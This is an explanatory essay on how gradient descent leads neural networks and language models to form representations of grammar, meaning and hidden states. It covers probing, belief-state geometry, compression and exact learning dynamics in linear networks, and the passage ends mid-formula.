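# Why gradient descent can discover grammar, meaning and self-models that nobody programmed

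## What does it mean for a network to learn an abstraction nobody wrote in?

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", giving "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. Today's models are neural networks, and during pretraining, the first stage of training, they only predict what comes next. Engineers write no code for nouns, plurals or speakers. Yet researchers who look inside trained networks find patterns of activity that correlate with such categories, though they disagree about how much to conclude from them.

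### How a network computes and how it learns

A neural network consists of simple units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed curve to get its own activity. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The task specifies what goes in and what should come out, but not what the hidden units should do. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that a procedure that determines when hidden units should be active thereby determines what they represent.

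Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) show the word "it" drawing heavily on "animal", the noun it refers to. Feedforward layers, which contain the neurons, work on one position at a time.

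Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average over all tokens is called cross-entropy, or the model's average surprisal. Heintz (2026) derives this loss from the idea that a good model gives its training data a high probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximizing into minimizing.

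Suppose the phrase above occurs twice in the data, followed once by "all" and once by "that". The two surprises are −ln 0.44 = 0.82 and −ln 0.08 = 2.53, so the average loss is 1.67, about the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely words.

To lower the loss, training changes every weight a little:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each weight. With a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, computes the gradient from a small batch of text instead of the whole collection.

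Backpropagation finds the gradients for all the weights in two passes. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would also find them, but a model with billions of weights would need billions of runs for a single update. The forward pass computes the activities and the loss. The backward pass works from the output towards the input, using the chain rule to find how strongly the loss depends on each unit's total input. The gradient for a connection is this sensitivity at the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit. Training starts from small random weights because two units with identical connections and weights would always get identical corrections, so they could never learn to do different jobs.

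People choose the architecture, the objective, the data and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes of weight). They do not supply a list of categories, and the loss never compares a hidden unit with a right answer about grammar. The categories come partly from the text, because the sentences people wrote follow rules. The architecture and the optimiser also influence them by making some solutions easier to reach than others.

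A representation is the pattern of internal activity a network uses to encode something about its input. An abstraction is a representation that many different inputs share because they have a property in common. If "the dogs", "several old judges" and "my keys" all produce patterns with a common part, and that part corresponds to being plural rather than to dogs or keys, the network has an abstraction for plural subjects. A table with one entry per phrase could give the same predictions for the phrases it contains, but it couldn't give any for a new phrase.

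### Two early networks

The idea that training alone could produce such categories is forty years old. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew two family trees of identical shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. Twelve relationship words, such as "father", "aunt" and "nephew", gave 104 facts about how these people were related. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to output everyone who had that relationship to the person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input made no two people more alike than any other two. But the 24 person units fed into only six hidden units, too few for each person to have one.

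After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one of the six units responded mainly to nationality. Another responded to generation, at an intermediate level for the middle one, and another to the branch of the family. Hinton's explanation was that features like these let one rule cover many facts. For example, if a unit marks a person as belonging to the oldest generation and the relationship is "husband", the answer must belong to the oldest generation too.

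None of the six units encoded the first person's sex, which did not help prediction because each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman). One of the relationship units did nothing except predict the sex of the answer. Hinton suggested that adding a word like "spouse" would have pushed the network to encode the first person's sex too. What the network represented depended on what reduced its error, so it could leave out a distinction that seems basic to people.

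Hinton then tested the network on the four facts left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Eight answers is a small sample, but simple association could not have produced the correct ones, because the first person in each fact had never appeared in training together with the right answer.

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in a series of sentences. The network received one word at a time, along with a copy of its previous hidden activity. Elman coded each of the 29 words as a string of 31 bits with a single bit switched on, so the code for "woman" was no closer to "man" than to "smash". The training text consisted of 10,000 sentences of two or three words, strung together with no marks between them. After six passes through the text, the network's outputs came close to the true frequencies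 of possible next words (mean cosine 0.916, where 1 means identical proportions).

For each word, Elman averaged the activity of the 150 hidden units over all the word's occurrences, then grouped the words by how similar their averages were. The resulting tree had verbs on one side and nouns on the other. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into human and non-human, and the verbs by whether they took an object.

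Two facts limit what we can conclude from this result. First, a program generated the sentences from templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun", so the categories already existed in the generator, and the network recovered them from word order. Second, averaging can create clusters by itself, a point Elman credits to Tony Plate in a footnote. Hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their averages would look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. To address this, Elman checked that single occurrences cluster too.

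### The argument that the input is too poor

Many linguists doubted that exposure to sentences could teach grammar. Noam Chomsky and others argued that the speech children hear contains too little evidence to single out the right rules, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. For example, to turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will", the auxiliary of the main clause, to the front and say "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A child might have guessed the simpler rule "move the first auxiliary", which works for "The man will leave" but here gives the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?"

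Sentences that separate the two rules are rare. An earlier estimate put them below 0.1% of speech to children, and *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.22%. Yet by about age four and a half, children consistently apply the rule based on structure. The argument concludes that children must bring biases specific to language, because the input fits several rules and it is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could choose the correct one from it.

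The step about general-purpose learners is open to challenge because it assumes they can't do something just because nobody knows how they could. What counts as evidence also matters, since a learner might work out one construction from examples of another. Researchers can test both points with language models, though most models train on billions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by age five.

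Yang and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on 10 million words of mostly transcribed speech, after removing direct examples of the disputed constructions. Guessing would score 50% on their test. The models scored 68% on islands (limits on where in a sentence a question word can originate), 78% on when "want to" can shrink to "wanna", 56% on question formation and 53% on which noun "himself" or "herself" can refer to. All four results are statistically above chance, but the last two only just. Models trained on 100 million words with the direct examples included still scored only 52% on question formation, and children learn most of the constructions from less data. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the test.

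These results count against the claim that such rules can only come from innate syntax, but they do not explain how children learn the rules from so little language. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro compare training to evolution rather than childhood, and conclude that it is no evidence about how children acquire language.

### Behaviour, probes and interventions

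The percentages above come from minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one grammatical point, one acceptable and one not. The researcher computes the model's average loss on each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the acceptable one has the lower loss. Most experiments on subject-verb agreement work this way. The method requires no theory of how the network works inside, but it doesn't show whether the model prefers the right sentence for the right reason. Yang and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences and cannot represent a clause. Trained on the same 10 million words, it scored 61% on question formation, better than the transformer.

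To test whether a network encodes categories such as noun and verb, researchers record its hidden activity for many words, label each word with its category, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activity. High accuracy suggests that the network encodes the categories, but the probe may have learned them itself from the labelled examples.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how serious this problem is. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it occurred. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

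| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, no hidden layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |

The two probes score about the same on the real tags, but the random tags show that the larger one could have reached a high score largely by memorising. Accuracy and selectivity can also lead to opposite conclusions. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), apparently because word identity was easier to read from the first.

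Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can learn random labels, after its own method scored 74% on them even though it looked highly selective by another test. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be described given the hidden activity. Researchers still use controls, though. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control probes to check that its real probes read more than a state's position in a chain of reasoning.

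Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in a readable form, not that the network uses it. A causal intervention can test whether it does. The researcher changes the network's internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If some direction in that activity encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, then shifting the activity after "the dogs" towards the singular should make "barks" more likely and "bark" less likely, without changing unrelated predictions.

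A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states one limit in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Ablation means removing something from the network's activity. If a network holds the same information in two places, removing one copy may not change the output, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the information was unused.

### What "emergence" should mean

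Writers on language models often call abilities emergent when they appear suddenly in larger models, or when nobody trained for them explicitly. Three-digit addition is a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly. Accuracy was 1% in a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Some of these jumps become smooth curves when the measure gives partial credit.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes a stricter use of "emergence", reserving the word for cases where a network succeeds at a task because of new coarse-grained representations inside it. "Coarse-grained" is used as in physics, where one can predict the flow of a fluid from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. The equivalent in a network would be a few internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual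 weights. Under this definition, a sudden jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and a benchmark score alone cannot establish it, because the claim is partly about the network's internal representations.

They also consider where the structure comes from. Atoms in a crystal form large-scale order through simple interactions, whereas a language model gets its order from a huge amount of human writing, and training adjusts every weight separately. The more of the world's structure the text already contains, the weaker the case for calling the result emergent. They take seriously one candidate for emergence, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello that formed an internal representation of the board. But they think there is only weak evidence that this representation drives the network's predictions, and they note a rival study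 that described it as a large collection of separate heuristics.

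## Why does predicting text reward tracking grammar and meaning?

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the remark and calls the intuition natural but not formal. We can make part of it formal without considering how training works, by calculating the lowest loss a model can reach if it treats two different situations as the same.

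### What it costs to merge two situations

Consider "The key that I found in the drawer is" and "The keys that I found in the drawer are". The words between subject and verb are identical, so a model can choose the right verb only if the subject's number is still available to it at that point. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves an exact formula for the best loss a model can reach with a given way of encoding situations:

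best loss = H(Y | C, W) + average over contexts c of [ Σₓ πₓ · JSₓ(c) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the situation behind the text | singular or plural subject |
| C | the rest of the context | "that I found in the drawer" |
| Y | the next token | "is" or "are" |
| x | a code; situations with the same code are merged | one shared code, or one for each number |
| πₓ | how often code x occurs | 1 if merged, ½ each if separate |
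| H(Y \| C, W) | irreducible entropy: the average surprise left when situation and context are both known | 0.469 bits |
| JSₓ(c) | weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence: how much the next-token distributions under code x differ from their blend | 0.531 bits if merged, 0 if separate |

If a model gives two situations the same code, it must make the same prediction for both whenever the rest of the context is the same. The best single prediction is the average of the two true distributions, weighted by how common each situation is. Predicting with this average instead of the true distribution adds some surprise in each situation (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The weighted average of these additions is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the merged situations have identical next-token distributions. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss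 only if it never merges situations that the training text continues differently. Dalla Riva's contribution is to apply this textbook information theory to the states of the world behind a text.

To put numbers on this, suppose that singular and plural subjects are equally common. After a singular subject "is" has a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1, and after a plural subject the other way round. It is convenient to count in bits, which use logarithms to base 2 (one bit is 0.693 of the natural-logarithm units used earlier). A model that keeps the two cases apart has an average loss of

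−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

A model that merges them can do no better than predict 50% for each verb, which gives a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit every time. The excess loss is 0.531 bits.

Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so the reward for tracking a distinction depends on how often it matters. If one token in 50 is a verb of this kind, tracking grammatical number saves an average of 0.0106 bits per token. If the distinction matters only once in a million tokens, it saves 0.00000053 bits, which is 20,000 times less. The reward also depends on how much the distinction changes the probabilities. If they were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, ignoring number would add only 0.007 bits to the loss at each verb. Agreement in English is frequent and nearly deterministic, so tracking it is well rewarded, while a fact about one obscure village may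 come up too rarely to reduce the average loss much.

The formula rewards tracking grammar and meaning only because they help predict the next word. After "Mary broke the", the likely words are nouns for rigid, inanimate, medium-sized things, so a model that failed to separate "broke" from "fed" would predict the next word less accurately. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show how categories of meaning arise from such constraints, using sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". They record in a table which subjects can follow which attributes, then use singular value decomposition to break the table into a sum of patterns, strongest first. The strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. They argue that the vectors a model learns for words and contexts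 line up with these patterns, under the simplifying assumption that training can set each context's vector freely. The model can learn the category "animal" without labels because "hunts in groups" and "stays warm-blooded" allow overlapping sets of next words. Elman's clusters of nouns and verbs also arose from constraints on which words can come next.

### Why not a lookup table?

The formula penalises a model for merging situations but not for splitting them. A model with a separate code for every situation also has zero excess, so a table with one row per context would satisfy the theorem as well as a grammar would. Such a table would lower the loss on text it had already stored.

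But no table could be large enough to cover new text as well. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, far more than any network has weights or any corpus has sentences. Very short contexts recur, which is why the 5-gram model in the last section predicted fairly well. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that long contexts almost never do. When a context has no row in the table, the table needs a fallback, and a uniform guess among 10,000 words gives a loss of 13.3 bits. A code for "plural subject" helps with any new sentence in which the model can identify the subject, and the network has to store the rule only once.

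*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that any predictor can serve as a compressor through arithmetic coding. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the piece for the token that actually came next, then repeats the process on that piece until the text ends. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text to a reader with the same predictor. Likely tokens shrink the interval only a little, so they need few digits. A token with predicted probability q adds about −log₂ q bits, which is its loss. The excess of 0.531 bits in the example is therefore extra file size at every such verb.

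Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia this way and compared the result with that of ordinary compression programs. They also calculated the compressed size with the predictor included, at two bytes per weight.

| Compressor | Compressed size | Size including the model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
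| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The small transformer had trained on the first tenth of the same file. Chinchilla, a large language model, predicts the text best, but its weights take up 140 times as much space as the text. Similarly, a lookup table containing all of Wikipedia would shrink the compressed file to almost nothing, but the table would be as large as the original. The combined size of the compressed file and the predictor is small only when the predictor contains regularities that it can use many times.

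The same calculation applies to the verb example. Over 10 billion tokens, a distinction that matters once in 50 tokens saves about 106 million bits, enough to store 6.6 million weights at two bytes each. The distinction that matters once in a million tokens saves about 5,300 bits, enough to store about 330 weights.

Ordinary training, however, does not penalize a model for using more of its weights. Engineers fix the number of weights in advance, and the loss does not depend on how many the model uses. The compression argument therefore explains why a short description of language would contain grammar, but not whether training prefers short descriptions. Dalla Riva reaches a similar conclusion from the theorem. Among all encodings with zero excess, the simplest one merges every pair of situations that the training text does not distinguish and keeps all the others separate. Reaching that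 encoding requires a preference for simplicity in addition to the loss.

### Inferring a situation the text does not state

So far we have assumed that the situation is known. In real text the model must infer it from the words, often with incomplete evidence, so the best it can do is estimate how likely each possibility is. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that are always in one of a few hidden states. At each step the generator emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities, and the reader sees only the tokens. A belief state is the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after reading the tokens so far.

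One generator that Shai and colleagues describe repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. If the reader sees "10" instead, the random bit is equally likely to have been the 0, in which case the next token is 0, or the 1, in which case the next token is 1. The reader should therefore predict 50% for each token in both cases, but needs to remember which pair came first to predict the token after that. For example, if the next token is 0, the following token must be 0 after "010" and 1 after "100". In that case, a predictor that had merged "01" with "10" would lose nothing on the first of these two tokens and a full bit on the second.

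This explains why a model that predicts only one token ahead would keep information that helps predict later tokens. For example, it can be worth tracking whether the subject is singular or plural through the clause "that I found in the drawer", even though this has little effect on the next word there.

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained transformers keep such information by training small ones on sequences from hidden Markov models. Their first generator, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs reached by all possible sequences form a fractal. The team fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the correct belief, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still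 worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the outputs formed a single blob, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

Their second generator emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that didn't affect its next-token prediction. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the team could see it only by combining all the layers.

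In theory, a recurrent network such as Elman's must show this result at the optimum, because its hidden state carries everything it retains from the past. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and recompute the belief when needed, so Shai and colleagues offer the extension to transformers as a hypothesis. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second training objective, predicting the model's own next hidden state, to make transformers learn belief states.

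The 2024 experiments found beliefs in a network's activity but did not test how the network computes updates to them. Later work has begun to examine that computation. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information between positions to build up the belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small transformers after they had read two tokens that shared a hidden cause. The transformers' activity was almost exactly a sum of one contribution from each token, much as Bayes' rule adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale. The direction of that activity identified the variable still to come, even in contexts held out of training.

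### From toy generators to English

All of these generators are tiny, and nobody can write down the hidden states of English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour. A new transformer with 110 million weights then trained on the text alone.

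A linear probe on this transformer identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer that fully knows the process. The probe matched the ideal observer's beliefs moderately well (R² = 0.49). Much of that match requires no information about the ring, since a control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions reached 0.41. There was no gap between the two models in the text before each document's first switch, where information about the ring could not help. So the transformer seems to have learned something about how the hidden variable moves, though its advantage over the control is small and Jerpelea did no causal tests.

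In models trained on real text, researchers have to search for beliefs without knowing what they should look like. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for groups of features whose joint activity forms a triangle or a similar shape, as a belief over a few possibilities would. Thirteen groups looked promising. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also did well on an intervention test, and it seems to encode grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third. But its second-person corner was hard to identify from the text, and random groups of features scored up to 0.358 on the intervention test, close to its 0.419. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

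Evidence also conflicts on whether large models use the beliefs that can be read out of them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave pretrained models sequences from hidden Markov models and compared several candidate representations by intervening on each. A "soft n-gram" had the most reliable effect on the output, and it is closer to statistics over short runs of tokens than to a belief about hidden states. But *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Balcells and colleagues in which open language models rebuilt the belief geometry from sequences in their prompts, and this geometry causally affected their output. The evidence for belief states is strong in small transformers trained on known generators but still weak for English.

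### What the loss leaves undecided

The argument from the loss has three gaps, and the first concerns distinctions that text does not reveal. If two states of the world lead to the same text in every context, no training text can reward a model for telling them apart. One example is which way up a coin landed when nobody wrote the result down. If language could express a distinction but the training text never includes a context where it matters, training doesn't reward the model for tracking it either. Dalla Riva adds a less clear-cut group of distinctions that matter a great deal to people but hardly change the next token, such as whether a proof is valid or a program is correct. This leads to specific predictions about where models will fail, which a later section covers.

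A network can keep distinctions it has already learned even when its current objective doesn't reward them. Li and colleagues first trained small transformers on hidden Markov sequences, then trained them further with a reward that ignored part of the hidden state. Ignored information that still affected the next token stayed more than 90% as readable as before, while ignored information that did not affect the next token kept between 57% and 100% of its readability. The latter nearly disappeared only in long runs with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

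The second gap is that the theorem concerns which situations a model distinguishes and does not directly constrain its neurons or layers. Dalla Riva defines a model's encoding by its behaviour, so two situations share a code if the model makes the same predictions for both in almost every training context. The theorem requires different codes for "the dog" and "the dogs", and also for "the dogs" and "the keys", since dogs bark and keys do not. But it does not require the codes for "the dogs" and "the keys" to have anything in common, and a common part is what makes an abstraction for plural subjects. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer that illustrates how much freedom this leaves. Rick Goldstein chose its weights by hand, and it solves the two-random-bits task perfectly, but its beliefs cannot be read out by a linear map.

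Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether trained networks develop common parts anyway. They ran five small generators side by side and combined each set of five outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the generators as separate. A network could track every combination of the generators' hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each generator separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers used about 11 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242.

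The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made tracking the parts separately less accurate than tracking them jointly. The transformers' representations still reached roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. Under heavy noise they expanded to more dimensions, but only later. Since the early representations gave a higher loss than joint tracking would have, the tendency to separate the parts must come from the architecture or from gradient descent.

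Finally, the theorem describes the best possible model, but training may end at a different model or pass through very different ones on the way. When every training context is unique and has just one recorded continuation, an existing theory predicts that the best model places contexts with different continuations equally far apart, regardless of meaning. Zhao and colleagues studied this case with toy languages, one of which paired inputs such as "dark red, small circle" with the label "red circle" and gave each of the 800 inputs its own ID number so that none repeated. After 30 passes through the data, red circles were closer to red squares than to blue stars in the transformers' internal activity. By 10,000 passes this structure had faded and the labels were moving towards equal spacing. Larger models formed the early categories more strongly and later moved closer to equal spacing, so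 limited capacity cannot explain the early categories.

The result is consistent with Dalla Riva's theorem. The theorem averages over everything that could follow a context, but these networks were trained on one fixed continuation thousands of times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once, and short contexts recur in that text with different continuations. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a model trained that way would ever reach the later stage.

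## How does gradient descent build a representation step by step?

Tracking whether a subject is singular or plural can help a model reach a lower loss, but that does not explain how the network learns to track it. Each step of gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current weights, so a representation of grammatical number can form only if a long series of small changes leads to it.

### How an error at the verb reaches the subject

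Suppose a half-trained model reads "The keys that I found in the drawer" and gives "are" and "is" a probability of 50% each. The model computes a score, or logit, for every word, and a fixed formula then turns these scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a logit is the word's predicted probability, minus 1 if that word came next. If the next word is "are", the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the logit of "are" and +0.5 for the logit of "is".

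The model predicts the verb at the position of "drawer", but an attention head there may draw information from "keys", and the backward pass carries the gradient along the same route in reverse. A simplified version of this route has three numbers. A weight w = 0.5 sets how strongly a unit responds to "keys", the attention head passes on 20% of that unit's activity, and the result is multiplied by a weight v = 0.5 and added to the logit of "are". The gradient at that logit is −0.5, so the gradient for w is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises from 0.5 to 0.505, and the unit will respond slightly more strongly to "keys" next time, although the error occurred seven words later. If v or the attention were zero, the gradient for w would be zero, and the error would not change how the model processes "keys".

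A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the full gradient is a sum over pairs of positions. Each term measures how the loss at position j depends on the weights as used at position i, where i is no later than j. The terms where i is earlier than j connect "are" to "keys". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much these terms matter by training transformers without them, which they call myopic training.

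One experiment trained a two-layer transformer on a series of random numbers. The correct output was usually the current number, but with probability p it was a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a model this small, so it is easier to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it for later. With p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never needed. Ordinary training still reached a scaled error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training, which ignores how the computation at one position affects errors at later ones, and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Errors at later positions can therefore create a representation that doesn't help the prediction at its own position.

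In small language models such as GPT-2, removing the later terms did much less harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that the features these models compute for the next word are mostly useful for later words too. They also conclude that computing features specifically for later words becomes noticeable only in larger models, such as one with 2.8 billion weights. Grammatical number is probably already useful for predicting the next word, because the word right after "keys" can be a verb.

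### Why shared patterns grow fastest

The gradient from the sentence "The keys that I found in the drawer are" makes "are" more likely after "drawer", after this exact string of words, and after any plural subject. These changes separate only when gradients from many sentences add up. "The key that I found in the drawer is" pushes the prediction after "drawer" the other way, so the changes tied to "drawer" cancel and those tied to the subject's number remain.

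Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, sets out the arithmetic for two training examples, a and b. Suppose the network can improve on each example in two independent ways, one of which is the same for both. The total gradient is

g = g_a + 2g_ab + g_b

where g_ab is the shared part and the other two parts help only one example each. The shared part is twice as strong, so the weights move twice as far in that direction. With 10,000 examples, a component common to all of them has a strength of 10,000, while 10,000 unrelated components of the same size combine to only √10,000 = 100.

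Chatterjee tested this on 60,000 images of handwritten digits by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. A shuffled label is unrelated to the labels of similar images, so the network has to learn it separately. A network with one hidden layer eventually fitted every version of the training data perfectly, but it took longer when more labels were wrong. Within each mixed set, it learned the correctly labelled images faster than the mislabelled ones. The evidence is indirect because the network's weights determine which examples count as similar, and those weights change during training.

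The explanation also works best early in training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that once the network gets most examples right, a few hard ones dominate the gradient. Chatterjee's own measurements show such a change when 25% or 50% of labels are shuffled. The correctly labelled images contributed most of the early progress, but after a few steps the mislabelled ones contributed most. Adding up gradients therefore explains why a network learns common patterns first, but not why it would stop after learning them.

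### A network whose learning has an exact solution

For most networks, nobody can write down how the weights will change over a whole training run. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) does this for a linear network with one hidden layer. Linear means that each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties.

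An enlarged version of one of their examples has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. The two animals share four properties, such as moving and eating, and the two plants share four others, such as having roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, which the previous section used to find categories in a table of words and contexts, splits the table of items and properties into patterns of two strengths. The patterns for "animal" and "plant" have strength s = 3, and those that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose have strength s = 1.

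Let a be how much of a pattern the network has learned so far. It starts near zero and ends at s. Because the signal passes through two layers, a is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight times the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights are equal, each is √a, and the product grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

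Growth is slow at first because a is small, fast in the middle, and slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the starting value, and the unit of time depends on the learning rate. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half-learned the pattern:

t = (1/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 takes ln(2,999)/6 = 1.33 units of time, and one of strength 1 takes ln(999)/2 = 3.45. So the network learns that canaries and salmon are animals well before it learns to tell them apart.

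| Time | "Animal" pattern (final value 3) | Canary-salmon pattern (final value 1) | Output for "salmon can move" | Output for "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The last column shows a mistake that the training data never contained. At time 2 the network has learned that half of the animals fly, but not which half, so its output for whether a salmon can fly is 0.47. The error disappears as the network learns the finer pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, like the belief that worms have bones. Gradient descent lowers the total error over all items and properties, and the fastest way to do so can temporarily raise the error on a single property of one item.

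The solution also gives the activity in the hidden layer. At time 2, canary and salmon both have a value of 1.21 along the direction for "animal", but only +0.16 and −0.16 along the direction that separates them. The two items share most of their internal activity because they share properties, which makes "animal" an abstraction. As in Hinton's and Elman's networks, the similarity does not come from the input code.

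A network without a hidden layer could compute the same outputs, since two successive linear layers are equivalent to one. But its patterns grow at the rate s − a, without the factor a, so if they start at zero, they all reach half their final strength at the same time, t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the example, its output for "salmon can fly" would stay at zero throughout. The order from broad to fine therefore comes from how gradient descent acts on a product of weights, not from what the network can represent.

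Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues analysed categories hidden among many irrelevant items and properties. The network can learn a category only if

signal-to-noise ratio × (items in category × properties in category) / √(all items × all properties) > 1

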